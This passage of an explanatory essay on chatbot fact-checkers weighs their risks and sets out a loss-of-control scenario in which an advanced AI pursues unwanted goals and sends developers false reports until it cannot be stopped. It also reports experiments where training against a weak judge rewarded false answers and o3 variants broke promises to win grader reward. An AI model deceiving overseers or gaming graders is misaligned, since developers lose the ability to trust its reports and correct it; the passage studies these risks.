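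The objection is therefore stronger against a single compulsory checker than against an optional one that shows its sources, since users can read the evidence and reject the verdict. A private checker could still be influential inside a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the chatbot's company already shapes its answers through training, so a checker would extend that existing power. Many useful checks also concern claims that no government has much interest in distorting, such as the correct dose of a common medicine.

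### From false answers to loss of control

In the most serious scenario, an advanced AI system pursues goals that its developers don't want and gives them false reports about its work. The developers believe the reports, and by the time they discover the truth, they can no longer stop the system. A reliable checker could have flagged the false reports earlier.

Some evidence supports parts of this scenario. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that training against a weak judge can reward false answers. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, versions of o3 without safety training broke promises when they expected the grader to reward it. The rest is conjecture. The *International AI Safety Report* finds early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some consider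 such scenarios implausible.

It is also uncertain whether a chatbot fact checker would help. A web search can't establish whether an AI system ran a safety test on a company's computers. A checker for that claim would need access to logs, code and experimental data, so it would be a different tool from one that checks health advice. Experience with scoring claims and training against the scores might still carry over. Hilton hoped that solving the simpler problem would prepare researchers for harder versions in which AI systems help people with the evaluation.

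Hilton was referring to this step when describing the research as a gamble. The details of how people evaluate accuracy may not matter much, because many procedures might be good enough to avoid the worst outcomes, and the main obstacles may lie elsewhere. Hilton also expected work on truthful models to be most useful if AI powerful enough to transform the economy was still 10 to 40 years away and arrived gradually. If it comes sooner, researchers will have less time to apply what they learn from chatbots to supervising more capable systems.
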